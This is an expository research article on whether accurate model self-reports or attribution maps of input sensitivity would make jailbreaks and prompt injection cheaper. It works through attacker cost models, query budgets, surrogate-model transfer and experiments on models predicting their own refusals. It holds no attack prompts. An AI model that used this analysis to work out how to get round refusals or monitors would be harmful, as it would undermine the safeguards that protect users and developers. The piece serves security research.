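# Does accurate knowledge of input sensitivity make prompt attacks cheaper?

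## Input sensitivity and prompt attacks: the basic ideas

Input sensitivity is how much a language model's output changes when a given part of its input is removed or altered. Researchers measure it to debug models, to find out which passage of a document an answer depends on, and to catch models relying on details that shouldn't matter, such as a person's name in a request for legal advice. The same information might also help an attacker who wants a model to misbehave. Knowing in advance which few words of a prompt determine whether the model complies or refuses would leave the attacker fewer changes to try. How much this would reduce the attacker's work depends on how people estimate sensitivity, and on what the attacker can see and spend.

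### Tokens, prompts and attacks

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. The model's output is therefore a probability distribution, and the text a user sees is one sample from it. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts generating text: the user's question, any standing instructions from the company that runs the application, and any documents or web pages the application fetches.

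In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user, who diverts the model from the user's task by hiding instructions in material it will read, such as a web page. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls this indirect prompt injection and attributes it to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. An attacker who plants text on a web page may never see the rest of the prompt, which matters here because the model's sensitivity to any one word depends on the surrounding text.

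Many systems also have a monitor, a separate classifier or model that checks inputs or outputs for misuse. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes how developers layer safeguards in this way, across training, deployment and later monitoring, to limit the damage when one fails. A monitor also has inputs and an output, so the definition of sensitivity applies to it too, with its verdict in place of the model's answer.

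A harmless example shows how a model's output can depend on a single letter in its prompt. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of four-option exam questions with a hint, such as "Hint: A", added at the end of each. They picked the letter in the hint at random. On some questions the model gives the same answer with or without the hint. On others it switches to the answer named in the hint, whether or not that answer is right.

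### Defining sensitivity

Write $M$ for the model, $x$ for the input, $\tilde{x}$ for some part of it, and $x \setminus \tilde{x}$ for the input with that part removed. Li and colleagues then define the influence of the part as

$$d\big(M(x),\; M(x \setminus \tilde{x})\big),$$

where $d$ is some measure of the difference between two outputs. In the exam example $\tilde{x}$ is the hint, and $d$ can be as crude as 1 if the chosen letter changes and 0 if it does not. Removing part of an input and running the model again to see what changes is called input ablation. Anyone who does this for every token of a prompt ends up with a sensitivity map: a score for each token, for how strongly it affects a chosen output.

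The formula is simple but leaves a lot open. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examined 26 removal-based explanation methods and found that they differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise each feature's influence.

Removing a word from a sentence can leave text unlike anything the model normally sees, so the output changes for reasons unrelated to the word. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) compares several workarounds. Some replace a whole sentence with end-of-text markers, while another fills the gap with words that a second model predicts, to keep the prompt looking ordinary. To measure the change in output, one method uses the drop in log-probability of the tokens the model originally wrote, and another uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures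 how far the entire distribution over the vocabulary has shifted. *ContextCite* (2024) instead counts a source as relevant if removing it changes the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two.

The choice of behaviour matters more for language models than for the image classifiers on which much of this work began, because a language model returns a long text rather than a label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists deciding what counts as the prediction as the first difficulty. A map for the probability of one particular sentence need not resemble a map for whether the whole answer is useful. Summarising sensitivity by scoring parts one at a time is also known to miss the effect of repeated information. If the prompt contains the same hint twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, so both get a score near zero even though together they determine the answer.

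*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses two tests of whether sensitivity scores are accurate. The first removes the highest-scoring parts of the input and measures how far the probability of the original response falls. The second removes random sets of parts, adds up the scores of the parts that remain in each case, and checks how well ranking the shortened inputs by these sums matches ranking them by the actual probability of the original response. Both tests treat the measured effects of deletion as the ground truth, so a sensitivity map is accurate in this sense if it correctly predicts those effects.

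### Four ways to estimate it

Ablation itself is the most direct method. It requires no view of the model's internals, only the ability to send prompts, though it works far better where the provider returns probabilities along with the text. What it costs is runs. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, score each part $s_i$ of a context $C$ by the drop in log-probability of the response $R$ to a question $Q$:

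$$\log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}).$$

That takes one run for the intact prompt and one more for each part. A document of ten paragraphs with ten sentences each would need 101 runs. Liu and colleagues reduce the number by scoring whole paragraphs first, then only the sentences in the highest-scoring paragraphs. If they keep two paragraphs, the same document takes 32 runs, 21 of them on a much shorter text. They also reuse stored intermediate results and use a small model in place of the large one. Together these shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times faster in some settings, but most of them work only if whoever is measuring runs the model themselves.

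Someone who sees only text needs more queries, because the same prompt can produce different answers on two tries and a single comparison therefore reveals little. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) replace a token with one close in meaning, sample several answers to each version of the prompt, and test whether answers to the altered prompt differ from the original answers more than the original answers differ from one another. With ten samples per version and one replacement per token, a prompt of twenty different tokens would take 210 queries.

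Gradients are the second method. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient is the rate at which the output changes as those numbers change slightly. A single backward pass, a calculation that runs through the network in reverse, yields the gradient for every token at once, so the number of runs no longer grows with the length of the prompt. The method requires access to the weights and a lot of memory. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common version, gradient times input, as a local, first-order technique. This is a weakness because deleting a word is not a small change. One remedy is to average gradients over a series of steps between a blank input and the real one, but each step adds computation, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the total prohibitive for a model with a trillion parameters.

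Attention weights take almost no extra computation to obtain, but they also require access to the model's internals. Many components called attention heads each assign weights to the earlier tokens when the model computes the next one. Averaging these weights is an unreliable way to estimate which tokens affect the output; it works for some models and fails badly for others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, answers a question about the shortest field goal in a football report. One head concentrates on the three field-goal distances, as one would hope, but others attend to apparently unrelated text, and the average is highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

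They fixed this by learning how much to trust each head from 2,000 training examples, with 32 ablations each. This training takes about as much computation as 64,000 ordinary runs of the model, but it is done only once. Each new map then takes less than half the time of a single run, whereas ablation needed at least 32 runs for similar quality. The learned scores also consistently beat plain gradients, with a fraction of the computation.

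All three methods count as attribution, meaning any method other than the model's own report that assigns responsibility for an output to parts of the input. The remaining method is to ask the model, which takes only a chat window and one query. The quality of the answer depends on the model's self-knowledge of sensitivity, its ability to state correctly which parts of an input determine its own output. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, object that such explanations rely on the same process being checked and may be plausible but made up. Models without special training do the task poorly, though Li and colleagues improved them a great deal by fine-tuning them on the results of real ablations.

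That improvement is the reason to worry that attacks could take less effort. For a closed model, outsiders can't access gradients or attention, and ablation takes many queries. If self-reports became accurate, any user could get something close to the ablation result by asking one question.

### Where, which way, and what instead

When a model refuses a prompt, an attacker would benefit from knowing where the decisive tokens are, in which direction to change them, and which replacement will work. A sensitivity map shows only where the decisive tokens are.

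A token's score measures what happens when that token is removed, not what would happen if another token replaced it. In the exam example, the letter in the hint gets a high score. Anyone can guess that changing it to C might produce the answer C, but that guess comes from understanding English, not from the map. With refusals, the right replacement is seldom so obvious. The words that trigger a refusal may well be the ones that state the request, so deleting them would delete the request too.

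Direction comes from the gradient. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks on machine-learning models, set this out for a classifier. Near a given input $x_0$, the probability $f_c$ of a class $c$ is roughly

$$f_c(x) \approx f_c(x_0) + w_c^{T}(x - x_0),$$

where $w_c$ is the gradient. Large entries of $w_c$ mark the features that matter most, and their signs show which way to push each feature to raise or lower the probability. An attacker with the weights therefore gets location and direction in one calculation. A sensitivity map made from the same gradient keeps less. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, for instance, add up the absolute values of a token's gradient to get its score, and that step throws the direction away.

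For text, even knowing which direction to move in does not tell an attacker which replacement token to use. A pixel can be made slightly darker, but tokens are discrete. As Rauba and colleagues point out, the smallest possible change to a token is a jump to its nearest neighbour, and a first-order estimate may be badly wrong over that distance. The attacker therefore has to test candidates on the model or a similar one. Current vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, so a twenty-token prompt allows some two million single-token substitutions. Knowing the one position that matters reduces that to about 100,000, which is still a large number to test.

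Self-reports could in principle reveal more than which parts of an input affect the answer. Li and colleagues trained their models to predict both whether the answer would change if the hint were removed and what the new answer would be. But predicting the effect of an arbitrary rewording is harder than predicting the effect of a deletion.

### What an attacker can see and spend

White-box access here means access to a model's weights and internal values, and black-box access means having neither. NIST defines a white-box attack more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, and also recognises gray-box cases in between. Query access also varies, as NIST notes, because some services return log-probabilities and others return only text. This difference matters a lot for measuring sensitivity, because an attacker with log-probabilities may need only one run per ablation, while one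 without them has to sample repeatedly.

An attacker who lacks white-box access to the target can study a surrogate, an open model used in place of the closed one, and hope that the findings carry over. NIST notes that some attacks do transfer, which makes open-weight models a feasible way to develop attacks on closed systems. Sensitivity can also transfer, at least between closely related models. In the AttriBoT experiments, scores from models with one to eight billion parameters correlated highly with those of a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. An attacker targeting a closed model may not have access to such a related model. Rezaee and colleagues instead train a separate network on the target's observed prompts and responses, then use it to estimate which prompt sentences influenced a given output sentence. Once trained, the network needs no queries to the target, but collecting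 the training responses takes many.

Researchers score attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempted goals that an attack achieves within a stated budget. This is usually a query budget, the number of requests the attacker may send to the target for each goal. A success rate means little without its budget, because the same attacker can succeed far more often with more attempts. The International AI Safety Report's update found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, which is certainly too simple an assumption, they would succeed about 7% of the time with one attempt and over 99% of the time with a hundred.

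To find out whether sensitivity information helps, we need to compare guided search, which uses a sensitivity signal to choose which edits to try, with unguided search, which doesn't. Both should be allowed the same number of queries and the same amount of computation, including whatever is used to get the signal. If an attack makes three queries to the target after a week of computation on a surrogate model, counting only the queries would understate the resources it used.

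### An older worry

The suspicion that explanations help attackers predates today's chatbots and grew out of research on image and text classifiers. Much of the early hope was that explanations would help defenders instead. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) noted a belief that attribution maps made classifiers safer, because a person could see when an input had misled the classifier. They then built altered images that fooled both the classifier and its map. Accurate explanations raised a separate concern. A 2020 survey by Liu and colleagues observed that the gradient that explains a classifier's decision also gives the most effective local direction for overturning it, so for images, attack and explanation were nearly the same calculation. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) stated the concern most plainly in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models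 (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, writing that an adversary who learns which features matter most to a black-box model can use that knowledge to design more effective attacks. They made this remark in passing, in a review of related work, and did not quantify how much the adversary would gain.

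## What a sensitivity map could save an attacker

A simple cost model gives a rough idea of the gain. Suppose a model refuses a prompt, and an attacker tries one edit after another until an edited version gets the answer. Call a token decisive if replacing it could turn the refusal into an answer. Let $p$ be the chance that an edit falls on a decisive token, and $s$ the chance that such an edit works. If the tries are independent, each succeeds with probability $ps$, and the expected number of queries is

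$$Q = \frac{1}{ps}.$$

A sensitivity map raises $p$ but not $s$, since it shows only where the decisive tokens are.

Let $F$ be the cost of getting the map, $c$ the price of a query, $r$ the chance that a query costs the attacker the account, and $L$ the loss if that happens. The expected cost of one success is then

$$F + Q(c + rL),$$

with $F = 0$ for an attacker who has no map. Published cost estimates take a similar form. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget spent on each goal by the share of goals achieved. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, multiply the price of an attempt by the number of candidate jailbreaks tried before one works and the attempts spent on each.

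Neither formula includes the risk of losing the account. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fair ASR* that commercial services limit how fast customers can send queries, and that repeated adversarial queries can lead to warnings or suspension. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. That figure isn't enough to calculate $r$, because nobody outside the company knows how many offending queries led to those bans.

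### An invented example

In a made-up example, a prompt has 40 tokens, 4 of which are decisive, and $s = 0.05$. The prices below are also made up. An attacker who picks positions at random has $p = 0.1$ and needs 200 queries on average. A map that raises $p$ to 0.6 reduces the average to about 33.

If each query costs 1 cent and has a 1 in 500 chance of losing an account worth $20, its expected cost is 5 cents. The unguided search then costs $10 and the guided one $1.67 plus the cost of the map, so for a single goal the map is worth having if it costs less than about $8.33. If the risk per query grows as suspicious queries accumulate, the saving is larger, because the attacker avoids the riskiest queries.

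Even a perfect map would leave $1/s = 20$ queries, so it can cut the search here at most tenfold. The absolute saving depends on how hard the target is. With $s = 0.005$, the map cuts the queries from 2,000 to 333 and saves \$83, but with $s = 0$ it saves nothing.

Timm and colleagues' results follow this pattern, although they tested guidance from a red-teamer's experience, not from a sensitivity map. They combined known jailbreak techniques at random into 1,000 candidates and had the red-teamer choose another 500 combinations. A candidate passed if it worked on at least 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. The red-teamer's set had 385 passes against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the random set, which was twice as large, had 63 and 18. No candidate from either set passed against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For Grok and Gemini, the success rates of the two approaches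 rose and fell together across the ten pairings of model and misuse area (a rank correlation of 0.93). This suggests that the red-teamer was hitting the same weak points more often, not finding new ones.

### Many goals

An attacker with $n$ goals can spread the cost of the map across them. If one map serves every goal, it is worth up to $n \times \$8.33$, or $833 for a hundred goals. But this requires the map to carry over from goal to goal while the successful edit does not, which is an odd combination. A token's sensitivity depends on the text around it, so a new request may need a new map. If the successful edit does carry over, the attacker searches only once and the map saves $8.33 in total.

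Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a reusable jailbreak by random search would cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A map that cut the $58 sixfold would save $48 once, or about 5 cents per request over a thousand requests. On the two models that resisted every candidate, they estimated that it would cost at least $14,200, if a reusable jailbreak exists at all. The same sixfold cut would save at least $11,800. So a map would be worth most against the best-defended models, provided it worked on them, but we have no reason to assume from the model described above that it would.

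An attacker could more plausibly reuse the tool that makes the maps. For example, the attention-based estimator of Cohen-Wang and colleagues has to be trained first, but each map then takes little compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the training took as much compute as 64,000 queries. The attacker in the example, who saves about 167 queries per goal, would make up for the training after about 385 goals. If a model is trained to report its own sensitivity, the developer does the training and the attacker only has to ask the questions.

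### Asking the model or measuring it

Suppose the attacker sees only text. Measuring sensitivity directly means sending the intact prompt and 40 versions, each missing one token. At ten samples each, these 41 prompts take 410 queries. The table compares this with self-reports, on the generous assumption that every method raises $p$ to 0.6.

| How the attacker gets the map | Queries for the map | Total for one goal | Total for ten goals sharing a map |
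|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| One self-report | 1 | 34 | 334 |
| One self-report per token | 40 | 73 | 373 |
| Removing each token, one sample | 41 | 74 | 374 |
| Removing each token, ten samples | 410 | 443 | 743 |

For a single goal, careful measurement takes more than twice as many queries as the search it is meant to shorten, and it produces a net saving only from the third goal onward. Using one self-report instead saves queries from the first goal.

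Ten samples may be more than the attacker needs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got different verdicts across runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single sample agreed with the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one. Larsen recommends ten samples when pooling results across temperatures, but only one at temperature zero. An attacker who can set the temperature might therefore need only about 41 queries.

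Firm refusals are a bigger obstacle to measurement. If removing a token lowers the chance of refusal from 99.9% to 97%, ten samples will still all be refusals about 74% of the time, and the token will look irrelevant. An attacker who sees only text could make 410 queries and find no sensitive tokens. But each measuring query is also an attack attempt, so a few might succeed outright.

The self-report rows hold only if the model answers accurately. In the exam-question tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B got the effect of removing the hint exactly right 83.4% of the time after training and 8.9% without training, but those questions have few possible outcomes. Their model also answers about one removed part at a time, so a full map of the example prompt would take 40 questions, almost the same number of queries as removing each token once. The large reduction in queries requires a model that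 can name the decisive tokens in one answer. The questions are also not necessarily safer to send, because each must include the prompt under study, which a monitor may still flag.

Still, a self-report that takes one query to get doesn't have to be very good. In the example, it saves queries if $p$ is above 0.1005, which is barely better than chance. But a misleading report with $p = 0.05$ lengthens the search from 200 queries to 400. Li and colleagues warn that people should check self-reports against more rigorous methods where the stakes are high. An attacker needs no separate check, since every edit tests the report.

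With the model's weights, measurement becomes cheap enough that self-reports add little. Removing tokens takes 41 runs on the attacker's own hardware, with no account to lose. Long prompts need not be much harder. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that someone with gradient access can estimate the effect of removing each token, to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, with on the order of

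$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

evaluations of the model. The length of the prompt does not appear in the formula. The proof assumes that the output responds smoothly enough when tokens are partly suppressed, and the experiments used a model with only one billion parameters.

Attackers without the target's weights could measure an open model's sensitivity map and use that instead, but it may not transfer well. Rauba and colleagues ranked words by importance for seven models and found that the correlations between pairs of models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44. These correlations fluctuate when there are few samples, so noise may explain some of the disagreement. If maps do transfer this poorly, an attacker facing a closed model from an unfamiliar family has the most to gain from accurate self-reports.

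### Where the assumptions could fail

The model treats each decisive token as acting alone. Suppose instead that a refusal depends on two tokens. If it requires both, removing either one ends the refusal, so both score high and one edit is enough. If either token is sufficient, removing just one leaves the refusal in place, so both score near zero, like the two copies of a repeated hint. Finding such a pair by removing two tokens at a time would mean testing up to 780 pairs, or 7,800 queries at ten samples each.

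Research on ordinary predictions suggests that joint effects are few. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) breaks a model's output into joint AND and OR effects and finds that only a few of the $2^n$ possible sets of tokens matter much. *SPEX* (2025) recovers joint effects by masking many different sets of words, and relies on the effects being few and mostly involving small sets. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs fewer model runs because effects of larger sets usually come with effects of the smaller sets inside them. But the effects of smaller sets are averages over many maskings, and may not show up when an attacker removes one token from an otherwise complete prompt.

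A good map can also be more useful when tokens act jointly. Suppose an edit must change two of the four decisive tokens at once. Two random picks from 40 tokens are both decisive once in 130 tries on average. If each guided pick is right with probability 0.6, independently of the other, both are decisive 36% of the time, about 47 times as often. The saving can therefore be larger than the sixfold saving in the original example.

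A model's account of its own sensitivity may be least accurate near the refusal boundary, where the attacker is working. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then sent them the request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7% of the time overall, but only about 78% of the time on requests near the boundary, which it refused in some wordings and answered in others. Predicting a refusal is a different task from naming the words that cause it, but a model that gets worse at the first seems unlikely to be reliable at the second. Part of the difficulty is that behaviour near the boundary varies, which would make a measured map less accurate too.

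The example also assumes that an attacker without a map picks positions blindly. If an ordinary reader's guesses about which words matter give $p = 0.4$, the search takes 50 queries without a map, and a map that raises $p$ to 0.6 saves 17 queries, or 83 cents. The unguided attacker's $p$ probably matters more than any other number in the example, because the words that make a request objectionable are often obvious.

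Finally, the attacker may have a method that takes fewer queries than editing tokens. In He and colleagues' tests, randomly varying whole prompts succeeded on 81.3% of goals with an average of 42.5 queries, or about 52 queries per success by the formula in *TRACE*. A sensitivity map can save an attacker who already has this option at most that many queries per success.

Guidance can also take more computation to produce than it saves. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the work factor from computer security, which is the computational effort needed to break a system, and counts all the computation an attack uses. On Qwen2.5-7B, a gradient-guided attack used about 400 trillion operations per prompt to reach a 50% success rate, while an attack that chose among fixed templates used about 23 trillion. The two attacks differ in much more than the gradient, so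 this comparison does not isolate the gradient's effect. The gradient runs were also inexpensive, taking at most ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 goals, or three minutes per goal.

### What an experiment would have to show

Success rates alone can hide how much a map helps. In the invented example, an attacker limited to 10 queries succeeds 5% of the time without the map and 26% with it. With 500 queries, the rates rise to 92% and almost 100%. The query limit can even reverse which of two attacks does better. He and colleagues found that one attack succeeded more often than another with five queries (60.5% against 43.5%) but less often with a hundred (91.5% against 96.0%).

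Some scores that account for queries would also change little if an attack needed far fewer of them. The score in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), for example, subtracts at most 0.2 from a success, even one that uses the whole query budget. For the worry to hold, experiments would have to establish the following.

1. On prompts that the target refuses, a map finds decisive tokens more often than a competent reader does. Beating random positions is too easy a test.
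2. Edits at those tokens still work, which means that the answer serves the original goal and not just that the refusal ends.
3. The same search does worse without the map, or with its scores shuffled among the tokens, while the method of writing replacements stays the same.
4. The saving appears in queries per success, with failed goals included, and over a range of budgets.
5. The saving remains after the experimenters add the cost of making the map, including queries, computation and any training the attacker has to pay for.
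6. The guided attack also beats the best unguided attack available to the same attacker, not just its own unguided version.
7. More accurate maps save more. For self-knowledge in particular, the self-report has to save more than a measured or borrowed map that the same attacker could get for the same money.

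## Tests of what models know about their own sensitivity

A self-report's usefulness to an attacker depends on how often it is right. Researchers have tested whether models can tell that a given part of the input changed their answer, whether they can predict their own refusals, and whether they can write an edit that would change their answer. Most of this work used harmless material such as exam questions, film reviews and house prices, so applying the results to jailbreaks requires some inference.

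### Predicting the effect of a hint

The most direct test is the one with exam hints by Li and colleagues. They ran a target model on each question with and without the hint, and wrote the outcome as a sentence of fixed form, stating whether the answer changes without the hint and what it then is. They then trained an explainer model to produce that sentence from the question and the hint alone. The training minimises

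$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\tilde{x}}\Big[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\big(T(M, x, \tilde{x}) \mid x, \tilde{x}\big)\Big],$$

where $T(M, x, \tilde{x})$ is the true outcome of removing the hint $\tilde{x}$ from the input $x$ of the target $M$, and $p_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the probability that the explainer gives to the sentence stating it. An explainer that gives the right sentence a probability of 0.8 incurs a loss of 0.22, and one that gives it 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.3. If target and explainer start as the same model, the explainer learns to describe itself. More exactly, it learns to describe itself as it was before this training, because the target stays fixed.

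The training set for each target had 12,642 questions, so producing it took about 25,000 short runs. The test set had 1,395 questions. An explanation counts as an exact match only if both halves of the sentence are right. The F1 score in the table covers the first half. It gives changed and unchanged answers equal weight so that a model can't score well by always guessing the more common outcome.

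| Target | Explainer | Exact match | Does the answer change? (F1) | Answer without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 63.8% | 74.2% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 56.7% | 71.3% | 67.8% |
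| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 8.1% | 33.4% | 15.5% |

Untrained Qwen reported only 8.6% of the time that the hint had changed its answer, although the hint did so on about two thirds of the questions. Its 8.9% exact match may be too low. It named the right letter on 96.4% of the questions where nothing changed and nearly always reported no change, so it should get an exact match on at least a fifth of this test set, which would still be far below 83.4%.

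The comparison between explainers tests what Li and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis, which is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain them. The results for both models support it, but Qwen explained itself 25 percentage points better than Llama explained Qwen, while Llama's advantage in explaining itself was only 7 points. In explaining whether the hint mattered, the task closest to a sensitivity map, Qwen was almost as accurate about Llama as Llama was about itself (71.3% against 74.2%). An attacker who had already collected ablation results from Llama could therefore train a different model on them and lose little accuracy.

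Some of the advantage probably comes from the half of the task that asks for the target's answer without the hint, since a model can name that answer by answering the question itself. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that Qwen3-8B gets 73% of this exam right. An outsider who knew every correct answer would therefore name Qwen's answer roughly 73% of the time. Llama did so 71.6% of the time and Qwen 90.6%, presumably because Qwen repeats its own mistakes. That is a kind of knowledge about its behaviour, but it has little to do with knowing which words affect its answer.

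Even a model with a perfect score might be unable to produce a sensitivity map. The question always names the hint, so the explainer never has to find which part of the input matters. The hint always comes at the end, and there are only eight possible explanations: changed or unchanged, with one of four letters. The hint's wording is also fixed for each target, and Li and colleagues chose it so that it would change some answers and leave others alone. A model might do well by learning how unsure it has to be for this kind of hint to change its answer, which would not help it find the words that trigger a refusal. Li and colleagues mention that the method could be extended to find adversarial triggers, and the code is public, but the experiments did not include any.

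### Can an outsider make the same prediction?

Privileged access matters because an attacker can get guesses about the target's sensitivity without querying it. If the target's report contains only what anyone could guess from the prompt, a competent reader or a model on the attacker's own computer could make the same guess.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence that models have special access to facts about themselves mixed. In one experiment it describes, a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements on matters such as whether a sentence is grammatical tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a further negative result, in which models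 predicted their own sampling temperature no better than they predicted that of other models.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports one of the more favourable findings. A separate predictor was better at working out how a model would behave when given the model's own explanation of its answer than when given explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but Gemma 3 models, which do not write such reasoning, also had an advantage.

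In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) questioned an experiment in which models had seemed able to read their own internal values. The original researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by a value computed inside the model, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The models did well, but in one version of the task, a simple classifier did at least as well using only the word embeddings, before the network had processed them. In another version, Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels used to define the internal value, so that the groups no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. Accuracy then dropped close to what a model would get by always guessing the more common group.

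These experiments did not test which words matter, and Li and colleagues did include an outsider for comparison. Singh and colleagues note of earlier work on self-prediction that a model might predict its own answer by running through roughly the same computation that produces it. They don't count this kind of simulation as introspection in the strong sense, but a correct report is equally useful to an attacker however the model arrives at it. Simulating a refusal is probably harder than simulating the answer to a hint question, because a refusal is a property of a whole response and the answer to a hint question is a single letter.

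### Extending the test to refusals

Guo and colleagues found evidence for something like simulation. They took internal values from the model's processing of one question, inserted them into its processing of another, and recorded how far the answer and the explanation shifted. The correlation between the two shifts was 0.20 in untrained Qwen3-8B and 0.89 after training, which suggests that the model had learned to explain its answers using much of the same computation that produces them.

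Their main interest was a problem that the earlier study had set aside. Training a model to explain itself also changes its behaviour, so the explanations it learns go out of date during the training. Guo and colleagues added a second term to the loss, which penalises the model for departing from its original answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0} \,\|\, p_M\big).$$

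Here $p_{M_0}$ and $p_M$ are the output probabilities of the original model and the one in training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model's behaviour still changed somewhat, but its explanations changed with it. On the hint questions, trained Qwen described its current behaviour correctly 88% of the time and its original behaviour 78.5% of the time, even though all the training examples described the original. The same pattern appeared in four other models, including Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b.

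The examples did not have to come from the same model either. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen entirely on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which were true of Qwen on only 53% of questions, Qwen explained its own behaviour correctly 69% of the time. They also taught Qwen arbitrary answers to nonsense questions without giving it explanations for them, and it explained its behaviour on those questions with 90.5% accuracy. Most training runs took less than eight hours on at most two graphics processors. A developer could therefore probably get accurate self-reports of this narrow kind with little computing, and without repeating all the ablations after every update.

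The same paper also comes closest to testing jailbreaks. Guo and colleagues put a line describing the user's role before each request and trained Qwen to state whether it would still refuse, or still answer, without that line. The training requests included 14,624 harmless ones that models tend to refuse by mistake and 8,812 harmful ones. A second model judged which responses were refusals.

With a few worked examples in the prompt but no training, Qwen got between 14% and 18% of explanations right on each of three tasks: exam hints, moral judgements of Reddit stories, and refusals. Training helped least with refusals by one measure, which was how often the model's explanation matched its current behaviour when that differed from its original behaviour. The explanations matched 63% of the time for refusals, compared with 79% for hints and 82% for moral judgements.

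Part of the reason is a shortage of informative examples. Qwen's refusals were very stable across roles, and changing the role so rarely turned an answer into a refusal that the explainer never learned to predict those cases. Guo and colleagues describe this as a general limitation. Safety training makes a model refuse almost every adversarial prompt, with or without the part in question, so the correct explanation is nearly always that removing it would change nothing. The explainer then learns to give that explanation for every prompt.

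Firm refusals hinder an attacker's measurements for the same reason. A developer could use the model's internal probabilities to detect small shifts in the chance of refusal. But the labels in this experiment recorded only whether the model refused, and a self-report trained on such labels would be least informative on the best-defended prompts.

### Predicting refusals

In Gondil's refusal test, models predicted only whether they would refuse, not which words would make them refuse. The test used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics. The requests ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and each had two paraphrases.

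Accuracy can mislead in such a test, since a model that always predicts refusal will be right whenever it does refuse. Gondil therefore also used an index from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling a signal from noise:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}).$$

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The false alarm rate is the share of answered requests that the model had predicted it would refuse. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With 95% hits and 5% false alarms, $d'$ is $1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29$, and for pure guessing it is 0. $d'$ measures how well the model tells the two outcomes apart. Statisticians call this "sensitivity", but it is a different quantity from input sensitivity.

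| Model | $d'$ | Accuracy, all requests | Accuracy, requests it refused 20–40% of the time | Accuracy, requests it refused 60–80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

Llama had one of the higher values of $d'$ but the lowest accuracy, because it predicted refusal far too often. On requests it almost always answered, its predictions were right only 68.7% of the time.

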